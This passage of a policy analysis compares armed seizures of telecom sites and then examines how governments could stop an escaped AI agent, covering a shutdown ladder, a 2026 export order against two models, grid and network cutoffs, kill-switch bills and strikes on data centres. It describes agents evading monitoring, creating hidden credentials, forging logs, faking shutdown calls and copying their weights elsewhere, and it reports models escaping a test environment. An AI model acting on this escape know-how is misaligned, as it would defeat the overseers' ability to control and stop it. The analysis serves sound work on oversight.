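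Darfur, in the west, was largely under RSF control and had been without service for months. *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (Reuters, 2024) cites industry sources who said that RSF soldiers had threatened a national blackout unless engineers restored service there. Cutting service in Khartoum was therefore a way to force engineers to restore it in Darfur. According to Erwa, the RSF believed that Zain had cut off Darfur on purpose, while the company blamed destroyed towers, damaged fibre and a lack of fuel. If Zain was right, the engineers could not have met the demand from a control room. They needed safe roads and fuel deliveries in Darfur. Zain had asked the RSF to help with both, and Erwa said that the RSF agreed but did not follow through.

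The RSF probably lost much of its leverage because of the blackout. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's internet partially restored* (2024) reported that Sudani's engineers set up a replacement data centre in Port Sudan, on the army's side of the front. Sudatel's traffic began to return nine days after it had stopped. Zain's took 25 days, and MTN's had not returned by the end of March. Sudani's service came back first in the army-held north and east, while Khartoum and Gezira, including areas that the RSF controlled, stayed offline. The two armed forces had their own communications networks, according to an engineer quoted in Radio Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*, so the outage mainly affected civilians, who could no longer receive money or find out where the fighting was.

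Erwa said the RSF only had to stop the generators to cut the service. To restore it, he said, his technicians needed access to the controls again, and the work would become more complicated the longer they waited.

### Kherson, spring 2022

Russian forces occupied Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, from early March 2022. They wanted the city's internet to keep working, but through Russian networks. A local provider reaches the rest of the world through a larger carrier, and someone with access to a few devices at the edge of the provider's network can redirect its traffic to a different carrier. The new carrier can then control what customers see.

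Several weeks into the occupation, soldiers went to the offices of local providers and ordered them to give up control. "They came to them and put guns to their head," the owner of one provider told The New York Times, in an article that Goldstein Report reposted as *How Russia Took Over Ukraine's Internet in Occupied Territories*. He was based in Kyiv, so he may have heard this from others.

On 30 April 2022, internet service in and around Kherson went down. The local provider SkyNet came back almost exactly 24 hours later, connected through Miranda Media, a company in Russian-annexed Crimea, and the Russian carrier Rostelecom, according to the network analysts at Kentik. Cloudflare's *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine* records the same change of route. Ukraine's communications agency attributed the outage to broken fibre lines and a power failure, as The Record's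 *Russia reroutes internet in occupied Ukrainian territory through Russian telcos* (2022) reported, but it remains unclear whether anyone cut the lines deliberately.

Another provider, Status, held out for longer. In mid-May, the Ukrainian agency said that officers of Russia's National Guard had seized Status's office to force employees to connect to the Crimean network, and were threatening to take all the company's equipment, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops seize office of Kherson internet provider to reroute traffic* (2022). On 30 May both SkyNet and Status went offline. Their customers got service back over the next few days through Miranda Media, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the Times article. Status's traffic therefore seems to have been rerouted more than two weeks after its office was seized.

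Some internet providers destroyed or disconnected their equipment to keep it from the Russians, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia descends iron curtain over occupied land, cuts people off internet*. Others cooperated to save their businesses or to give people at least some connection. Dmytro Gudz, SkyNet's chief executive, cooperated under pressure from power cuts, wrecked equipment and the departure of the larger Ukrainian providers. His case is hard to classify as either obedience or refusal, because he and the occupiers both wanted to keep his customers online.

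The Russians succeeded in blocking Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Ukrainian news sites. But they started with a large advantage, because a Russian state company had laid a cable between Crimea and Russia after the 2014 annexation. Miranda Media and Rostelecom already had staff and a working network, so the occupiers only had to connect Kherson to it.

### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, and to the National Election Commission. The first soldiers reached the commission's headquarters six minutes after the declaration, before any reached the Assembly, according to The Korea Times (2024). About 300 soldiers entered the commission's buildings in all. They took the phones of five night-duty employees and occupied the office in Gwacheon, south of Seoul,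 for about three hours and 20 minutes, according to a commission statement reported in Asia Business Daily's *The Election Commission*. Asia Business Daily's *Opposition Lawmakers on National Assembly's Public Administration Committee Analyze CCTV* describes security camera footage of soldiers photographing the servers in the computer room.

The troops wanted the election commission's data, and did not aim to use its machines or deny them to others. Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister at the time, later said that their mission was to "secure evidence of election fraud." Yoon said that he had ordered an inspection because the commission's computer systems were vulnerable and it had not cooperated, according to The Korea Times' *Election commission chief slams Yoon's voter fraud claims* (2024). The Korea Times cited a report by the broadcaster SBS that Yeo In-hyung, the commander of military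 counterintelligence, had told the troops to bring computer forensic tools.

Troops entered the building with almost no difficulty, but they had trouble securing the servers. Representative Lee, a lawmaker, told The Korea Times that a Major Choi expressed disbelief at the order, was severely beaten and had to board a bus to the commission anyway. By Lee's account, when Choi's soldiers arrived, they put off carrying out orders they thought were illegal and ate instant noodles at a nearby convenience store. Meanwhile, the Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law, and the troops left. Lee credited the soldiers' "passive resistance" with preventing the removal of any servers.

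Other evidence supports part of this. The commission confirmed that the troops had taken no internal materials, and police obtained testimony that counterintelligence troops had waited near the commission and withdrawn after the vote, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Testimony That 'Prosecutors Also Come to the National Election Commission'*. Their reasons for waiting are less certain. Soldiers had good reason afterwards to say they had delayed out of conscience, and waiting would also have been the safe choice in Singh's coordination game, since nobody yet knew whether martial law would hold.

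Yoon's lawyers argued at a later hearing that the deployment was legitimate because martial law allowed warrants against the commission, as Park reported for Reuters. The Constitutional Court rejected this and removed him from office in April 2025. It held that sending troops to the commission had violated its independence, and attributed the Assembly's quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

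### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who went where | What the staff did | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 2021 | Soldiers to telecom data centres in several cities | Some resisted; most complied at gunpoint or under later orders | Denial, then use for surveillance | Half of connectivity gone within hours; full surveillance took years and a foreign supplier |
| Sudan, 2024 | The RSF, at three operators' data centres in Khartoum | Accounts differ; engineers elsewhere built a substitute | Denial, to force the return of service in Darfur | Two operators down on one day, a third five days later; one back after nine days |
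| Kherson, 2022 | Russian soldiers and National Guard to local providers | Some destroyed equipment, some cooperated | Use, through Russian networks | Traffic rerouted, one provider within a day and another after weeks |
| South Korea, 2024 | About 300 troops to the election commission | Five night staff lost their phones; some of the soldiers stalled | Possession of data | Building taken in minutes; no servers removed |

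In both cases where the captors clearly wanted to cut off service, they did so quickly and needed very little skill. Keeping it cut off was harder in Sudan, where the RSF could switch off the data centres in Khartoum but could not stop Sudani's engineers from building another one 670 kilometres away. Seizing a single site cuts off only the services that nobody can provide from elsewhere, which is partly why Lanfranchi and colleagues recommend decentralising Sudan's network.

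Soldiers needed technicians to use the networks in all three telecom cases, though some tasks required much less of the technicians than others. A threat seems to work best when the job takes minutes and the gunman can check the result. Rerouting a provider in Kherson came close to this, since one frightened or willing engineer could make the change and anybody could then see where the traffic went. Repairing the network in Darfur was at the other extreme. It took crews, fuel and spare parts in many places for weeks, and an engineer who failed could plausibly blame the war. Myanmar's surveillance system fell somewhere in between, as the junta brought in a supplier but still needed the operators.

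South Korea was the only case in which stalling defeated an order outright, and it was soldiers who stalled. In the other three cases the armed men obeyed, which left the technicians with fewer options. They could shut down late, break equipment or, as Telenor did, refuse one task while performing others. This caused delay, but the captors in Myanmar and Kherson could wait months. The Korean soldiers had to stall for only a few hours before the Assembly gave them a lawful reason to withdraw.

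Four cases, one of them a failure, are too few to estimate how often such orders fail. Even if they were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from below 1 per cent to about 81 per cent. They aren't a random sample, because a seizure that cuts off millions of people makes international news, while an order that an officer quietly ignores may leave no trace. Refusal is therefore probably more common than these cases suggest, and broader evidence on refusal is a better basis for estimates. Much of the detail about these cases also comes from anonymous employees, company executives or one side in a war.

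Differences in equipment are a further reason for caution. A captured telecom network still does its original job, on fairly standard machines that signals troops in many armies understand. An AI cluster depends much more on its own administrators and cooling engineers. Denying others the use of a site would also work differently, since no operator could replace a 300 MW site in nine days, as Sudani did with its data centre, though a finished model may already be running elsewhere. The nearest comparison for the daily work of keeping a captured AI site running may be the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian troops captured in March 2022 with its Ukrainian staff still at work.

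## Can a government stop an AI system by order or by cutting its power?

Soldiers in Yangon and Khartoum needed only hours and very little skill to cut off a network, partly because no court could stop them. A government that wants to stop an AI system lawfully has to find somebody with the right access and get that person to obey. In June 2026 the US government did this in under three hours. The Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, and the company switched off its two newest models for every customer in the world. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper published four months later, concluded that officials currently could not cut the power of an AI system that had escaped control both quickly and within the law.

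Both can be true. In June, officials knew which company to write to, that company could end access to the models everywhere, and it obeyed an order it thought was wrong. Colgan and colleagues consider a system that its developer can't or won't stop. In that case, officials have to turn to the data-centre operator, the network carriers and finally the electricity utility.

### From monitoring to the grid

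Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder of six steps. They consider an agent, an AI that takes actions on computers by itself. The deployer is the company that put it to work.

| Step | Who has to act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection from the network and withdrawal of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that no human knows about |
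| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled disconnection from the network | Carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Officials must reach many private companies, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
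| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Cutting the power comes last because it is the bluntest and most expensive response, and officials need it only if all five earlier steps fail. If each step fails one time in five and the failures are independent, all five fail about once in 3,000 emergencies. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could cause the failures itself, by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by taking over the computers that would carry it out. If an agent that can defeat the first step can usually defeat the next four, all five fail nearly one time in five.

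Agents that capable may not exist yet. Colgan and colleagues give evidence for only the first two steps. Agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and some have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

Denial is also harder at any layer of the ladder that has spares, because the layer fails only when all the spares do. If three carriers serve a data centre and each is 90 per cent likely to disconnect it on the night officials ask, the chance that all three do is 73 per cent. With ten carriers, it is 35 per cent. A finished model that runs at several sites is hard to stop for the same reason, because one surviving copy is enough to keep it running. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies could turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many of them, so there is "no single plug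 to pull."

Stopping the model may not stop the agent either. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness, a short program that gives the model its memory and puts it to work. If one company cuts the agent off, the harness can send its next request to another company's model. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops. This seems too strong, since a harness can't plan anything without a model, and a provider can refuse an account it recognises. But an order to a single developer may well not be enough.

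### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They do not base their argument on a threat to civilisation, because officials who faced one might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading model and trains them further for commercial cyber operations. It runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where several tenants rent space and power. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It also creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach.

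The agent supplies false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer can't help, because its licence gives it no operational control over the modified agent or the machines.

That leaves the building's operator, whose technicians can probably disconnect the tenant's racks from the network, the grid and the generators together. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping an AI in a single building "could be trivially easy", and he is probably right if the operator is willing.

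The operator has little reason to disconnect the system voluntarily, because it sees only a tenant who pays the bills. If the police call, the operator will probably ask the firm, which will answer in good faith that its logs show nothing wrong. The operator may have to pay damages if it disconnects a customer by mistake, but it is fairly safe from blame if it waits for a judge. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route when private firms won't act voluntarily, but the agent keeps working during the court proceedings.

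Officials may also have trouble finding the building, because an agent like this could run at many more sites than the giant ones that can train it, and the other sites are smaller and less visible.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had none of these difficulties in June. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report.

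The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it removed everyone's access to both models. Charlie Bullock, who was using Fable 5 at five o'clock, told Breaking Defense (2026) that it was offline by eight.

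The order cut off far more people than its wording required, because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans apart from foreigners and so withdrew access from both. Anthropic withdrew the two models through software, so nobody had to enter a data centre. It kept its other models available, so the machines presumably went on computing.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump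 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to new models, help from its technical staff and a significant amount of compute. Denial gave the government something to bargain with, as it did for the RSF in Sudan. It worked better here, probably because Anthropic could not serve Fable 5 from anywhere beyond the government's reach.

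This case may be weak evidence about rogue AI, because no AI had gone rogue. The government was worried that people would misuse Fable 5. Colgan and colleagues treat misuse separately from loss of control because a misused system still has an owner who can receive an order.

### Was the order lawful?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular leading AI model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

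It is unclear, though, whether export controls cover the use of a model over the internet. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what the controls could cover. The weights are plainly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. A dangerous answer might also count as technology, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. The order seems to have covered access to the running model, which is much less clearly technology. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and there would have been little need for it if the controls already applied.

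Rozenshtein still finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which appeared after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, is more sceptical. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also needed to show that Anthropic was "releasing" technology to them, and the bureau had earlier said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

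Commerce could reply that a customer who sends enough questions can train an imitation of the model on its answers, a technique called distillation. But the export rules already exclude a similar case. Sharing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, with a foreigner does not count as a release, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the courts with little to decide.

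Despite these doubts, Anthropic complied the same evening, while publicly calling the matter a misunderstanding. A doubtful order takes effect as fast as a sound one if the recipient obeys before disputing it, and a company with less than ninety minutes can hardly do anything else. The order's legal form may still have mattered. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. If so, Anthropic complied only once it received a formal order.

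### What happens when the grid connection goes

A utility can disconnect a building without an AI developer's cooperation, but Colgan and colleagues call a cut in grid power "at best a weak backstop." They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power on the site, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would have to act.

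Backup power is the simplest of these obstacles. Batteries and generators take over whether the grid has failed or a government has ordered the power cut, and the generators can run for many hours, or longer if someone brings more fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

If officials cut grid power, they would still have to either get the operator to stop its backup generators or block fuel deliveries until the tanks were empty, unless they bombed the building or relied on locks inside the chips. An operator willing to stop its generators would also be willing to switch off the machines, so the grid cutoff would be unnecessary. Cutting grid power is therefore most useful when the operator refuses, but that is also when the backup power is likely to stay on.

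Cutting grid power is probably less effective at ordinary sites than at famous ones. The largest AI sites increasingly lack full backup, so a power cut might quickly stop most of a giant training site. The colocation centre in the white paper's example is a more conventional site whose tenants pay for uninterrupted service, and it probably has backup generators for everything. However, some very large sites run on their own gas turbines, which the utility can't switch off.

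The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but they are usually meant to keep the grid supplied. An October 2026 emergency order could move large users on to their backup power, but a data centre would keep computing on that power.

Sudden disconnections can also harm other electricity users. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the grid, issued a "level three" warning about data centres. Roberts (2026) explains in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* that these can drop hundreds of megawatts of demand almost instantly, and that the disturbance can cascade into widespread blackouts. An official who took several large sites off the grid at once might cause such a disturbance. Disconnecting them gradually would be safer for the grid but would give the agent more time.

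### Thirteen minutes

An agent with access to its own weights may need only minutes to copy them over a network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can copy the whole model in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
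| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days 6 hours |

The June order was very fast for a government, but it still took up to two hours and 39 minutes to work. In that time, the 10-gigabit link could have carried eleven complete copies of the model. If the utility had cut the power instead and the generators had run for 24 hours, the link could have carried 108. A contested court order would probably take days.

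The machines stop only after people have detected the escape, decided on and delivered an order, and the backup power has run out. Cutting the power can prevent an escape only if all this takes less time than the agent needs to copy its weights and start again elsewhere. With one hour for detection, three for the order and 24 for the generators, the total is 28 hours, compared with 13 minutes for the copy. Colgan and colleagues concede in a footnote that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

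However, thirteen minutes is close to the best case for the agent. Many agents only send questions to a model over the internet and never have access to its weights. An agent that does have access must still use the whole link without anybody noticing, and it needs somebody to pay for accelerators at the other end with at least a terabyte of combined memory.

The table also suggests that limiting outgoing traffic would be an easier defence than issuing a faster order. If the machines that hold the weights could send only 10 megabits per second, copying the weights would take more than nine days, far longer than the 28 hours in the example. The limit would be a nuisance, but a model's answers to users are mostly text and need little bandwidth. The operator or developer would also have to set the limit in advance, and an agent with administrators' credentials might remove it.

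Disconnecting a data center from the network is more useful than disconnecting it from the grid, because an AI system running on generator power still can't copy itself elsewhere or break into a hospital's computers if it can't reach anything outside the building. This is much easier for the operator, who can pull the cables inside the building, than for officials, who have to find every carrier that serves it.

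Stopping an AI system is harder if copies have already spread around the world. In a 2025 assessment for RAND, Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably in that case. He thought that unilateral action at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient, so governments need to coordinate before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and its rivals

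In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. The bill would require companies that develop powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to restrict, slow, suspend or completely shut down those systems, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

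Under the bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Companies would report incidents to DHS within 15 days, and DHS could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the power would apply to systems that DHS deems capable of "catastrophic harm."

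Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is about what the imagined 300 MW data centre would earn in a day, so a company with many such sites could afford to disobey for a while.

The bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year for the bill to apply. These thresholds would exclude some of the most important cases. When Commerce wrote to Anthropic, Fable 5 was three days old and had earned nothing in the previous year, so the bill might not have covered it unless DHS counted all of Anthropic's models as one system. The mid-sized firm in the white paper would almost certainly be too small to be covered.

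The bill might not cover even the Hugging Face breach. It applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to third parties, but the breach began inside a test and OpenAI had not released the model.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. The proposal may well survive if it fails this session, because House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November and he will help set the House's agenda in the new year.

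Several other bills overlap with it. Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards for controlling agents, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and eight days later Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name. The FRONTIER Act, which is also bipartisan, covers audits, risk transparency and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new obligations in those areas, but one of its sponsors now proposes to let states keep stricter laws.

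California may act before Congress does. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, nearly two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This is a little unfair to Lieu's bill, which would at least require developers to keep a working off switch. The criticism is fairer for cases where the developer has lost control, because the bill's duties fall on AI companies and it would give landlords and utilities no new instructions.

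Many companies that use agents might not be able to stop them either. Kiteworks, a data security software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro. Kiteworks presumably sells to people who worry about this, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

### The cost of a mistaken shutdown

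Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use Lieu's bill immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to meet only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

The June order partly supports his worry about misuse. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and Sacks described the vulnerability as far more serious. But if Anthropic is right, the first use of export controls to withdraw an AI model was a false alarm that lasted nearly three weeks. Shanahan, a retired three-star general, told Breaking Defense that even companies on good terms with the administration would notice how suddenly it could damage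 their business.

Suppose that closing the imagined 300 MW site for three days costs its owner and customers $200 million in all. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is genuine, in which case the agent will do $2 billion of damage unless it is stopped. Let *q* be the probability that a shutdown would prevent that damage. A shutdown is worth the cost if *p* × *q* × $2 billion is greater than $200 million, or *p* is above 0.1/*q*.

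- If the shutdown works 80 per cent of the time, officials should act when they are more than 12.5 per cent sure.
- If it works only 20 per cent of the time, because of generators and copies elsewhere, they need to be more than 50 per cent sure.
- If the operator can isolate the one suspicious tenant for $20 million, and this works 80 per cent of the time, 1.25 per cent is enough.

A precise shutdown that causes little disruption makes the most difference. If nineteen alarms in twenty are false, *p* is 5 per cent, and isolating one tenant is the only option worth taking.

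This favours preparing, but mostly for measures inside the building. An operator would need to know which racks each tenant uses, which of them support hospitals or telephone networks, and how to switch off one tenant's power and network without affecting the rest. It could test the procedure, including the steps for the generators, on an ordinary weekday. Energy regulation could help collect this information, since large sites already depend on it for their grid connections. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility, has a separate rate category for cryptocurrency mining above 50 kilowatts, and the European Union requires operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use every year. Neither scheme records whether a site runs advanced AI models, but a similar one could.

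A tested procedure for cutting whole sites off the grid seems less worthwhile. It would do little against an agent on small, foreign or off-grid machines, and a mistake would be expensive. It would also be available to anyone in a position to give the orders. Rozenshtein notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days before the June letter that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Ninety minutes is too short for that kind of protection, but a long hearing would give an escaped agent the time it needs. One compromise would let officials immediately isolate a single tenant for a day or two, and require a judge's approval for anything longer or larger.

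The operator's staff would still have to believe the order. An engineer told by phone to disconnect a tenant whose logs look normal must decide whether the caller is really from the government. An AI agent that can forge a firm's logs may also be able to fake such a call, and use it to get the systems of the people trying to stop it disconnected.

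## What do military strikes on data centres achieve?

An air strike can stop a data centre without the cooperation of its staff, its landlord or a judge. Only the attacker's own forces have to obey orders. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026. In 2025, a widely discussed paper argued that the threat of sabotage, including such attacks as a last resort, could stop great powers from racing to build dangerously powerful AI. The 2026 strikes are some of the first real evidence about that argument.

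### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Nearly 60 AWS services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*. The disruption stayed local, as AP noted, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world.

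AWS designs its cloud to survive the loss of a building. It divides the cloud into regions, each with at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of each other. If one building fails, others can take over its work if they have enough spare capacity. A second attack in Bahrain in April disrupted another zone and took the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

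On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones. AWS admitted that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

AWS service in Bahrain and parts of the UAE was still down in late October, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). For Bahrain, the company promised only another update in early 2027. But most customers had long since moved. They had restored backups in other regions or copied data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

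Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) reports that Iran argued the sites were legitimate targets because they were "functional extensions of adversarial power", but says the sites mainly supported civilian services such as banking and healthcare. If the strikes were meant to weaken American military AI, they probably did little, since a military customer could presumably move its work to another region, as other customers did.

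### Kyiv and the Yandex sites

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites for about a month before Ukraine hit similar targets in Russia. Some Ukrainian data centres suspended operations, and one attack briefly cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

On 23 September an attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. The attack affected only about one in twenty customers because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a *Scientific American* article.

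Over four days in October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. They also hit a Sberbank site on 14 October and one belonging to the social media company VK on 18 October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). VK said its services remained available. The Sberbank site was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

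Yandex suffered much more. Its Vladimir site stopped completely, and several modules failed at its Kaluga site, which has a capacity of 63 MW according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. People across Russia had trouble paying, ordering taxis and accessing their files, and some arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but not three, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

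Two of the three sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 accelerators. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* gives peak speeds for them that add up to about 70 petaflops. An A100 can reach 19.5 teraflops in the high-precision arithmetic used to rank supercomputers, so the three machines probably contain around 3,600 chips. That is less than 2 per cent of the number at Colossus 1, the Memphis site that Anthropic leases, and the A100 is an old design. Yandex may own other accelerators, and it is unclear how many the drones destroyed. After the first strike, the company said it could not yet confirm whether the equipment could be restored.

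Most experts predicted in October that repairs would take months, if not years. But Yandex got its main services back by the end of the month, partly by opening a new cloud zone in 13 days, which one of its managers said normally takes months. Its engineers restored payments first. In the meantime, taxi drivers accepted orders by telephone and received addresses by text message. Yandex said it had recovered 97.16 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data and that the rest was lost because of damaged equipment and missing backups. These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in reassuring its customers. The recovery is compatible with the experts' predictions, because a service can return on other machines long before anyone has repaired the building.

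### Building in the Gulf after the strikes

The UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). This phase, Stargate UAE, costs about $30 billion, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target.

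By September, the UAE was revising the plan for the rest of the campus. Sources told Reuters that the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Construction of the first phase continued, and G42's data-centre division expected to deliver the first 200 MW before the end of the year.

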